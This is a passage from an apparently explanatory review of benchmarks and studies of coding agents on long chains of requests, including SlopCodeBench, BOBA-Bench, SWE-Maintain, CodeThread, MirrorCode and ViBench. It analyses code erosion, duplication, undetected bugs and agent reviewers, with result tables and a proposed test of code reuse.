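| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
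| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Composer 2 | 6.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The best strict score was 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 requests. The core tests cover only behaviour that the request mentions or shows explicitly, and the leading models passed them about two-thirds of the time. Most of the remaining failures therefore concern details and error handling. Opus 4.6 did slightly better than GPT 5.5 on the core tests but wrote much more eroded code, so a model can implement the main features well but still organise its code poorly.

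Erosion rose in 77% of the chains and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7, though some growth is natural as a program gains features. The rise in verbosity came mainly from structural duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of lines that break a rule for wasteful code rose by only 0.3%. The agents increasingly repeated code that the program already contained, while their style hardly changed.

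The clearest single case is Opus 4.7's work on a problem called forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Over eight requests, the tool's `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read the user's options with argparse, Python's standard module for that purpose, but by the eighth request the agent had replaced argparse with its own loop. Users can write an option as `--role admin` or `--role=admin`. Argparse accepts both forms without extra code, but the loop had a separate branch for each. The agent repeated this pair of branches for seven options instead of extracting a helper. If the user later wanted a clearer message for an option with a missing value, the agent would have to make the same edit seven times.

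Gabriel Orlanski, who leads the project, described a more direct failure in a January 2026 interview about *SlopCodeBench*. In the EVE Online problem, agents write a calculation for the first request and are explicitly told to use it in the fifth. He had often seen Opus write the calculation again and get it wrong, mostly at high reasoning settings. He gave no counts, and the models he was discussing are now old. Still, not knowing that the helper existed can't explain these failures, because the agents had been told to use it. He also complained that models avoid established libraries, for example by writing their own code to read data files, and that they almost never delete code.

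Orlanski, in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, blames a habit of copying and pasting instead of refactoring, but this habit varies by model. On an earlier version of the benchmark, he found that Opus 4.6 tended to copy code, while GPT-5.3 Codex tended to create too many layers of abstraction. Excessive abstraction is also a failure, because a reader has to follow a chain of tiny functions to learn what the program does. Counting helpers would therefore be a poor way to measure reuse, since an agent could write dozens that each have one caller.

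### Comparison with human code

High scores are hard to interpret without a baseline from ordinary code, so the researchers calculated both scores for 473 open-source Python projects, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks with two million lines.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |
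| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Popularity does not seem to explain the gap. Projects with at least 10,000 GitHub stars had an average erosion of 0.37, compared with 0.33 for those with fewer than 100 stars. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program.

The comparison of speed is weaker. Agents' verbosity rose more than six times as fast, by 0.0144 per request against 0.0022 per step in the human projects. But a request in SlopCodeBench adds a substantial feature, whereas a human step is the interval between two of up to 30 changes sampled at random from a project's history, which could contain a typo fix or a year of work. Verbosity also rose in more than two-thirds of the human projects, so slow decay is not unique to agents.

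No human programmers attempted the 36 problems. The human projects are ones that people have kept maintaining, often with reviewers who reject messy changes, while each agent worked alone and was told to do no more than meet the specification. A fairer comparison would give a few programmers the same requests in the same order, without telling them what comes next.

A high verbosity score can also reflect a reasonable decision. Hugging Face's `transformers`, a widely used library of AI models, is an outlier at 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This means developers have to repeat some fixes, but a change to one model cannot break the others.

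### Asking for better code

If agents write messy code because nobody asks for clean code, a better prompt should help. The standard prompt tells the agent to implement the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do." The researchers compared it with two alternatives on three models. The anti-slop prompt lists faults to avoid, such as huge functions, deep nesting and needless checks. The plan-first prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

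| Model | Prompt | Strict | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
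| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt made the code much cleaner. With it, GPT 5.5's code scored 0.21 on erosion, well below the human average, and 0.21 on verbosity, close to the human average. So at least one model of early 2026 could write code with human-like scores when asked. However, the programs usually still got worse from one request to the next, at about the same rate as without the prompt. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with.

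Part of the improvement may come from describing the metric to the agent. For example, the prompt warns against variables used only once, which the verbosity rules flag. With the anti-slop prompt, strict scores fell in most of the six comparisons and rose in none. GPT 5.5 passed 18 requests instead of 29, though the size of that drop is uncertain because each figure comes from a single run.

The experiment also provides little evidence about reuse, because neither prompt tells the agent to look for existing helpers before writing new code. The anti-slop prompt may even discourage refactoring. After the first request, it instructs the agent to focus only on the new features, and it lists "A ton of helper methods" among the faults to avoid. An agent that follows both instructions has some reason to leave the seven pairs of branches in forge unchanged. A more relevant test would include the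 instruction "search for code that already does this, and move it into a shared function if necessary" in the prompt.

### Newer models

The paper's models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The online results table, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, adds several that came out later. These are some of them, with GPT 5.5 for comparison:

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Erosion | Verbosity | Duplicated lines |
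|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 0.79 | 0.39 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.4% |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 13.3% | 28.1% | 0.75 | 0.36 | 20.3% |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 | 3.3% |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.2% |

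The best strict score has barely improved. GPT-6 Astra passed 32 requests, three more than GPT 5.5, although models improved greatly on many other benchmarks in the same period. One possible reason is that a gain on most of the tests may not raise the strict score. Core-test results rose somewhat, to 74.0% for Opus 5.5 at medium effort.

GPT-6 Astra's code has a verbosity of 0.16, which is below the average of the human projects. Duplicates make up 1.9% of its lines, compared with 11.2% for Opus 4.6, but its erosion is still well above the human average. The agent apparently copies much less than older ones but still concentrates decisions in large functions.

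Raising the effort level had inconsistent results. Opus 5.5 wrote far fewer duplicates at extra-high effort than at medium, but it cost about four times as much and passed three fewer requests. GPT-6 Sol's duplication rose from 2.5% of its lines at medium effort to 20.3% at extra high.

These figures should be read with caution because the table does not show which prompt each run used. Its three GPT 5.4 entries exactly match the paper's runs with the standard, anti-slop and plan-first prompts, but all three have the same label. Low verbosity among the newer entries could therefore come from the prompt as well as the model. The wasteful-patterns column is also inconsistent with its definition. It lists 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's lines as matching a rule, yet verbosity, which should include all those lines, is only 15.8%. The duplicate figures do not have this inconsistency.

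HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for working with coding agents, has run the benchmark on Opus 5 and later on other new models. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* reports a comparison on six problems with a total of 30 requests. Fable and Sol each passed 10 of the 30 requests under strict scoring. HumanLayer ran Kimi K3 through two hosting companies, and it passed eight requests with one and seven with the other.

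The subset was easier than the full benchmark, so a third of the requests does not necessarily mean a large advance on 14.8%. Tabbit's summary of the run, which its publisher marks as unverified, identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and names the six problems. Snorkel AI rates four of them easy, one medium and one hard, whereas the full benchmark has 12 of each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14.3% on the full benchmark. HumanLayer's founder, Dex Horthy, also warned that the sample was small and the differences were within the margin of error.

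Horthy's second piece of evidence comes from his own company, HumanLayer. For three or four months, it let agents develop a product with little supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether they would clean it up. They did not, and the company abandoned the resulting 30,000 to 40,000 lines. HumanLayer benefits from this conclusion because it sells software meant to keep engineers in control of such work, and the experiment had no comparison group. But it covered a longer period and a larger program than anything in SlopCodeBench.

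### Refactoring on instruction and building libraries

An agent may fail to refactor because it can't or because it doesn't think to. RefactorBench, an early benchmark, tests whether agents can refactor when told what to reorganise. Its 100 tasks each involve several files of a popular open-source project. In the original experiments, agents given the basic instructions completed 22% of the tasks, while a human developer working under a short time limit completed 87%.

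That result is now mainly of historical interest. In the StateHarness comparison, ordinary Claude Code failed to complete most of the chains, but it made most of the individual follow-up edits once told what to change. In SlopCodeBench, the agent gets no instructions to reorganise code and duplication grows, which suggests that noticing the need to reorganise is a separate difficulty.

In other benchmarks, extracting shared code is the stated task. MiniCode (2025) has agents move the code that several programs have in common into one library. This resembles removing duplication from a real project, but agents again know from the instructions that there is code to combine.

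LibraryDesignBench, which Snorkel AI lists among its benchmarks, measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. Opus 5.5 has the highest pass rate, 48.9%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 47.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 45.1%. This is a sensible criterion for long projects too, because an agent that starts a new session knows no more about its earlier helpers than another agent would. If a helper has an obscure name or confusing arguments, the agent is more likely to write the function again. But a benchmark of this kind gives the second agent a library to use, whereas an agent in an ordinary project first has to discover that a suitable helper exists.

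### A proposed test of reuse

None of these scores directly answers whether an agent uses a helper it already has. The following test is a proposal for measuring that, not an existing benchmark. It follows the conversion of amounts in `spend` through three requests:

1. The user asks for `add`, which converts amounts to cents.
2. The user asks for `import`, which needs the same conversion. The request describes only the bank's file and the expected result, and does not mention any existing code.
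3. The user wants every command to accept amounts with a currency sign.

After the second request, the researchers record whether the agent reused, copied or rewrote the conversion code. To check this without relying on function names, they can copy the workspace and change the code that `add` uses to convert amounts so that it returns one cent too many. If `import` then also stores amounts that are one cent too high, both commands use the same code. If `import` still stores the correct amounts, it has its own conversion code, and a tool that detects duplicates can help show whether the agent copied the old code or wrote new code.

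| What the agent did for `import` | Altering the code for `add` also affects `import` | Structural duplicate | Places to edit for currency signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the existing helper | Yes | No | 1 |
| Moved code out of `add` into a new helper and called it from both | Yes | No | 1 |
| Copied the code | No | Yes | 2 |
| Wrote a new version | No | No | 2 |

Researchers should distinguish between an agent calling an existing helper and creating one, because only creating one involves refactoring. They can tell which the agent did by comparing the code before and after the second request.

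Before the agent attempts the third request, a reviewer counts the separate places that need an edit. The agent then makes the change, and hidden tests try a currency sign in every command that accepts an amount. Suppose a longer chain also has a `budget` command, and `add`, `import` and `budget` each have their own copy of the conversion code, so the reviewer counts three places. If the agent changes only the copies in `add` and `import`, it has found two of three, and `budget $200` still produces an error. Another agent with the same three copies might find them all, and its users would notice no fault, but the change would have taken three edits instead of one. Reporting both the number of places that need an edit and the number the agent found separates the extra work duplication causes from the agent's skill at handling it.

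Some chains should end with a change that applies to only one command, so that the test does not reward sharing code in every case. Suppose the bank starts writing "12,50" with a decimal comma, while users of `add` still type "1,250" for twelve hundred and fifty. An agent that simply edits the shared helper would fix `import` and break `add`. It should instead give the helper an option for the number format or separate the two conversions. With both kinds of chain in the test, an agent would do badly on some of them if it always shared code or never did.

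Three variations would help explain a failure. The researchers could continue the same session instead of opening a new one, to test whether the agent reuses a helper more often when it still has the conversation in which it wrote the code. They could supply a well-named helper at the start, to separate finding a helper from designing one. And they could explicitly tell the agent to use the existing conversion, to measure how often what Orlanski observed in the EVE Online problem happens.

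The test would need many such occasions. If an agent reuses a helper about half the time, 36 independent occasions give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and it takes roughly 400 to reduce this to five points. Several occasions in one chain would provide less information than the same number in separate chains, because an agent that has copied a function once may keep copying it.

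## Why later requests fail

Agents succeed less often on later requests in a chain, and there are two possible explanations. The first is poor structure, where duplicated or tangled code works but makes every addition difficult. The second copy of the conversion code in `spend`, for example, does no harm until it causes a later request to fail. The second explanation is undetected bugs, where the agent broke something during an earlier request and later requests build on it.

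The two explanations make different predictions. Suppose a developer and an agent each write a version of `spend`, and both versions pass every test so far. If poor structure causes the later failures, an agent should do worse on the next request when it starts from the agent's version, and the gap should widen as the program grows. If undetected bugs cause them, the two versions should be equally good starting points unless one contains a fault, such as the `report` that leaves out the last day of the month. Repairing that fault should then improve the results of later requests.

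Three experiments from 2026 made comparisons of this kind. None of them used a commercial editor.

### What BOBA-Bench counts

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* takes 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers a run of consecutive commits that changed both code and tests. Language models wrote the request descriptions from the developers' tests, without seeing the developers' code. The developers' changes had to pass every hidden test. Ten models attempted each chain eight times in the command-line harness mini-swe-agent.

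According to the abstract, agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time, but 51% when the requests form a chain. The 51% measures whole chains rather than individual requests. It is the chance, averaged over the ten models, that one attempt at a chain ends with a program that passes every hidden test still in force, so one unrepaired bug is enough to fail a chain.

| Model | Final program passes everything | No failure at any step | At least one of eight attempts succeeds |
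|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% |
| Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 77.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| **Average of all ten** | **51.4%** | **39.6%** | **70.5%** |

The contrast between 95% and 51% is less informative than it seems. At 95% per request, compounding alone would leave about 36% of the chains free of failures, even if every request started from perfect code. The actual average is 39.6%, so compounding can account for it, as the paper acknowledges. The 51% is higher because it includes chains that the agent repaired along the way.

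The 95% is close to the models' pass rates of 93% to 97% on requests that started from the developers' code. Inside the chains, agents passed only 66% to 84% of requests when each one came up, but many of those requests started from code that was already broken.

Much of the difficulty also lies in particular chains. On their first attempts, all ten models failed the same 16% of the chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If the models failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in either group. Some requests may be hard because their descriptions, which no human reviewed, are poor. For a fifth of the descriptions, two strong models starting from the developers' code had failed all 16 attempts. In the chains, however, agents passed those requests only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than requests a model had solved, so the unsolved ones do not explain the overall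 result.

### The same request on correct and broken code

To find out whether inherited code matters, the researchers had agents attempt the same request starting either from the developers' code or from code the agent had written itself. The agent's code had passed all the hidden tests, after retries if necessary. Across eleven models, success on the agent's code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, and averaged 1 point lower. The disadvantage was statistically clear for only three models.

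The gap also did not widen as requests accumulated, as it would be expected to if poor structure were making later requests fail. For the five models in the first round of this experiment, it ranged from −2.4 to +1.7 points after four requests and from −3.3 to +2.8 points after 14. These ranges are consistent with a small effect of structure, but not with a steady decline.

Broken code made a larger difference. Averaged over the ten models, agents passed 93% of requests when no earlier request was failing, 88% when one was, 82% when two were, and 74% when three or more were. Part of this decline occurs because hard projects collect more bugs. The researchers therefore took the requests that came after a failed one and also ran them starting from the developers' code at the same point in the project. Agents failed these requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the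 developers' code.

Agents rarely repaired old bugs unprompted. After the next request, between 8% (Kimi K3) and 30% (Opus 5.5) of newly failing tests passed again. Over a whole chain, agents fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour that the request had not asked the agent to change.

### Agents as reviewers

If undetected bugs are the main problem, a second agent might find them. The researchers had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart written by the same model for the same request. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, but on average they judged only 53% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

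The average combines two groups of reviewers. Seven of the models approved most code, including 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models rejected about half of the wrong code but also 41% to 58% of the correct code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of the wrong code and 8% of the correct code.

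These cases were difficult because an agent had already submitted every wrong implementation as finished. A reviewer would presumably do better on a sample that included obvious mistakes, but the first agent is most likely to catch those itself, so this sample is the relevant one for evaluating a second check.

### What one message from outside achieves

In another experiment, the agent received a message after each failed request and had one chance to repair its work. The message stated only that verification had failed. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, and individual models gained between 1 and 22 percentage points. After an agent had repaired a failed request, its next request failed no more often than on code that had been correct all along. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help. Both results support the explanation that undetected bugs cause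 later requests to fail.

The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points and took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain. False alarms had little effect on completion, which fell by at most 2 points when the researchers randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions.

The paper's conclusion that agents are only as reliable as the checks they can reach goes further than this experiment supports. The hidden tests are about as good a check as anyone could have, but the message recovered only 8 of the 49 points that separate the agents from completing every chain. More than half of the misses remained after the repair round. A bare rejection tells an agent that it is wrong but doesn't help it find where. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failed tests once achieved as much as about three rounds of bare rejections, which fits the large effect of detailed reports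 in StaminaBench.

### SWE-Maintain

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter chains but applied the comparison to every later request. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 chains of three changes from 50 Python projects. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own. The instructions, model, harness and hidden tests are the same both times, and each request starts a new session.

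The experiment covered 1,996 pairs of runs across five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each run happened only once, so chance could produce a gap. The first request provides a check, because both runs in a pair start it from identical code. The difference there was 1.8 points in favour of the runs that later used the agent's own code.

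On later requests, agents completed the new task 5.6 points less often when they started from their own code. If all earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. Splitting the pairs by the state of the agent's code shows where the loss comes from:

| State of the agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
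|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The 14.0-point gap comes partly from the strict scoring, which penalises an inherited bug again at every later request. The 5.6 points are a better estimate of how much harder the new task became.

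When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage of starting from it disappeared. Pan and colleagues also excluded cases where the agent's earlier work had already solved the next task, or where they could not check whether it had. In the remaining cases, agents did 2.7 points better when starting from their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Where both runs succeeded, agents used only about 3% more tokens on their own code, which is little sign of the extra effort that working but poorly structured code should take to extend.

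About two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed earlier tests. In 28% of these failures, the agent had produced no valid change, so the feature was missing. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, where a hidden test may have required a name that the agent had no reason to choose. In 38%, the code ran but behaved incorrectly, and even in these cases agents did 4.4 points worse on the new task. The share of broken starting points depends on the agents tested. The best combination passed only 53% of first requests, so stronger models would leave less broken code.

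### How a bug or a design choice spreads

One chain in SWE-Maintain comes from `python_unidiff`, a library that reads descriptions of code changes. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash first had to add a function that accepts such a description as text. Its version dropped the line-ending characters when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. Next it had to let another part of the library accept text too. It did this correctly when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it didn't notice the bug in its line-splitting code and repeated the same method instead of using a shared helper, which left the bug in two places.

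A chain of requests from `parse_crontab`, a library that reads schedules for recurring jobs, shows that code can pass its tests and still make later requests fail. The first request was to make the library work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole module, but the agent replaced it only in the places that the task used. Both solutions passed the tests for the first two requests. By the third, the module contained newer code from the project's history that still used `xrange`, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

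This is a real drawback of a narrow fix, although the experiment exaggerates it. The developers wrote the newer code for their own version, where `xrange` still existed. An agent or developer adding to the agent's version would probably have noticed the error on the first run.

### CodeThread's contrary result

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* that agent code can be harder to build on than developers' code, even when it passes the existing tests. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. It first empties the functions that the task concerns and asks an agent to reimplement them. If the new functions pass the tests for existing behaviour, an agent then attempts the original task with the new functions and also with the developers' versions.

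The comparison covered 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Success rates were lower on the agent's code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, but GPT-5 did slightly better on the agent's code in that benchmark. Success rates fell by an average of 8.2 points on refactoring tasks and 4.1 points on bug fixes.

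Patel and colleagues then tested whether common measures of maintainability could explain the losses. They took 405 cases in which an agent had succeeded on only one of the two versions and compared the rewritten functions by length, nesting depth, number of paths through the code and variety of operations. None of these properties predicted which version the agent would succeed on.

When the agent's functions checked their input or handled errors differently from the developers' functions, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.8 times as high. For example, the developers' function might raise an error if a value is missing, while the agent's silently substitutes an empty one. Larger edits in the second step had a similar association. However, the statistical model explained little of the variation, and an AI judge could trace the failing test to a changed check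 in only about a fifth of the failures it examined.

These changed checks make the two explanations harder to separate. Code that substitutes an empty value where it should raise an error is arguably wrong rather than badly structured, but the existing tests don't cover that case. Part of the loss in CodeThread may therefore also come from undetected bugs.

Other differences could explain why CodeThread found a larger disadvantage than the later studies. It used older models, and some of its tasks come from large professional projects, where a flaw is harder to see than in a small library. Because these projects are public, the models had probably seen the developers' functions in training, which could make the developers' version easier to extend. The developer versions in Pan and colleagues' experiment had the same possible advantage, yet agents did no better on them when the tests passed.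 Nobody has run the three methods with the same models and projects, so the reason for the disagreement remains unknown.

### Why structure may still matter

The chains may be too short for bad structure to cause much trouble. CodeThread has two steps and SWE-Maintain three. BOBA-Bench has 20 requests per chain, but the longest series in which each request uses something from an earlier one typically has only about six links. Half of its chains also start with at most 1,232 lines of code. An agent can read a program that small in full before every change, so a tangled function causes little difficulty. In a program of half a million lines, the agent has to rely on the structure to work out which parts it can ignore.

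The comparisons also include an agent's program only if it passes all the tests, because otherwise it is not a fair match for the developers' version. Programs with very poor structure are probably less likely to pass, so the comparisons probably leave out the worst code. The finding that agent code is a good starting point therefore applies only to code that works, and it does not show that the structure of agent code is unimportant.

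Poor structure can also cause bugs that these studies attribute to inherited failure. If an agent updates only one of two copies of the conversion code in `spend`, the next request starts with a failing test, and the chain is counted as inherited failure even though duplication caused the bug. Agents often break unrelated behaviour in BOBA-Bench, which would fit this account. But so far the agents have done about as well on their own correct code as on the developers', and if their code were more tangled, they should have broken more when working on it.

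The failure of maintainability metrics is weak evidence that structure doesn't matter, because the metrics are crude. In `parse_crontab`, the better design was a definition a few lines long, which would barely change a count of lines or decisions. Pan and colleagues did measure broader properties, such as how many other parts of the program depend on the changed code, and none predicted when an agent's earlier work would hinder the next task. But they had only 36 such cases to learn from. Neither they nor Patel and colleagues included SlopCodeBench's erosion or verbosity scores.

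Finally, every experiment measured how well agents extend the code. Nobody has measured how hard the code is for developers to work with, which matters most to teams that still read what their agents write. Developers read far more slowly than agents and can keep less of a program in mind, so a 240-line function may take them hours even if an agent handles it easily. Patel and colleagues considered having developers do the second step but decided that recruiting enough of them was infeasible.

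The evidence suggests that undetected bugs are the main reason agents fail later requests in small Python projects, over chains of up to 20 requests. It does not show what happens in large programs or when people take over.

### Long projects with a program to compare against

If missing checks are what limits agents, then agents should be able to complete much longer projects with a good check. An existing program provides one, because anyone can run the old and new versions and compare the output.

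Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the evaluation organisation METR, uses 25 such programs. The agent has to write a complete replacement without seeing the original code or using the internet. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program with any input, read its documentation and test its own version any number of times. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent. It solves a task only if its version produces exactly the right output in every test, visible or hidden.

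Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they fell just short of the benchmark's standard. The agent had to devise the program's structure itself, so the result also shows that an agent can build on its own code for a long time without getting stuck. The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training, although their success was not closely related to signs of memorisation.

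Agents in MirrorCode have a much better source of feedback than the bare message in BOBA-Bench, but they still fail when the program is complicated enough. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when MirrorCode appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks.

The port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was far larger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, a job he would otherwise have expected to take a small team a year. Bun's existing tests, with about a million assertions, did not depend on the language it was written in, so the same tests could check the Rust version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and develops Claude.

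Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Willison (2026) supports this account, having found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than any published release.

But Sumner supervised the agents. He spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for the translation, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. When he started on the rest, the agents began undoing one another's work within two minutes, and he had to change their instructions. For most of the 11 days, he read their output, looked for problems and had Claude correct the process that produced them. The port also kept the structure of the original, so the agents did not have to design a program of that size.

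At least two further instances of Claude reviewed each piece of translated code and found serious bugs. In one case, the new code freed memory that another part of the program was still using. The Bun reviewers had an easier job than the reviewers in BOBA-Bench, who were 53% accurate, so the two results need not conflict. The original code defined the correct behaviour, and the Bun reviewers were told to assume that the translation was wrong. A false alarm did little harm, because another agent and the test suite would deal with it. Sumner does not report how many bugs the reviewers missed.

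Both projects are consistent with the claim that agents depend on their checks, but neither tests it, because nobody repeated the work with weaker checks. They also differ from a normal chain of requests, in which a user who asks for `report` for the first time has no older `report` to compare it with. The user has to work out the right total, and the next request may change it.

### Signs of correctness inside the model

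When an agent submits a wrong program, the numbers its language model computes internally while working may still contain some information that the program is wrong. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) looked for this information by training a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the current code would pass its tests and whether an edit had caused a regression.

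Across two models and two benchmarks, the probe reached an AUC of up to 0.83 for correctness. At that AUC, it would rank a correct program above an incorrect one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes could also predict the outcome of edits the agent had not yet made, with better than chance accuracy up to about 25 steps ahead.

The probe's 0.83 is not directly comparable with the reviewers' 53%. The probe learned from examples with known test results and tracked agents while they worked, when much of the code may have been visibly unfinished. BOBA-Bench's reviewers saw only programs that an agent had declared complete. A probe trained on half-finished code could easily fail on those programs, since the model may have no internal sign of a mistake it has fully overlooked. Running a probe on the silent misses in a long chain would show whether it can detect them. If it can,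 a harness could use it to send the agent back to work before the next request arrives, without relying on a user or a hidden test.

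## What the scores show about reliability in use

A program can pass almost all of its tests and still fail at the one thing its user needs. Two benchmarks from November 2026 measure how often agents deliver software that works completely. The best result is 65% on one and 18.5% on the other.

### Passing tests and finishing products

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tests agents on whole web products. The benchmark comes from Replit, a platform where people build software by making requests to an agent without writing code. Agents build 17 products that imitate widely used software, each through a series of about 14 feature requests (241 in total). Only the finished product is graded. A browser agent (a model that operates web pages as a user would) works through an average of 32 written test plans per product (544 in total), and a build passes only if it passes every plan for that product.

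Of the nine models Catasta evaluated, the three strongest passed up to 98% of the test plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. None of the models with downloadable weights produced a fully working product in any build.

Compounding explains most of this gap. If each of 32 plans has an independent 98% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is 0.98^32, or about 52%. The actual 65% is higher, which would mean that failures cluster in some builds, leaving more builds with no failures than if failures were independent.

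Both figures are maxima over three models, so they may not belong to the same one. The comparison still works, because the model that finished 65% of its builds passed at most 98% of the plans and would be expected to finish 52% or fewer. But the clustering may be slight. The expected share rises to 62% if the 98% is a rounded 98.5%, and it also rises if some products have many more plans than others. The result therefore gives little reason to suspect a special weakness in finishing products, since an agent that fails one plan in 50 will leave a fault in a large share of products with 32 plans.

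Most failed builds are close to working. At 98%, a build fails 0.64 plans on average, and if all of those failures fall in 35% of the builds, each failed build has about two. How much this matters depends on which plans fail. A shop whose sort button does nothing is still usable, while one that charges customers twice is not, but both count as failed builds. *NL2Repo-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build large libraries, describes the same problem: a verdict on the whole task misses how much of the work is usable, and a test pass rate can overstate it. The obvious solution is to publish both the whole-task result and the test pass rate.

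The strict score is rising quickly. Over three releases of one model family, the share of builds that worked completely on a single attempt rose from 3% to 53% on the eight public products, while the cost per build fell by more than half. By the same arithmetic, if a product has 32 independent plans, an agent that finishes 3% of builds passes about 90% of plans, and one that finishes 53% passes about 98%. Cutting the failure rate per plan to a fifth is therefore enough to explain the rise. To finish 95% of products, an agent would have to pass about 99.8% of plans, which means cutting the remaining failures to roughly a twelfth.

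In the post *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, software trainer Gorman (2026) argues that nobody has corroborated evidence of reliable long unattended runs, and that there are good reasons to believe nobody ever will with this kind of technology. The best result, 65%, is consistent with the first claim. The second is harder to defend after scores rose from 3% to 53% in three releases, although that rise doesn't show that the last few percent are achievable.

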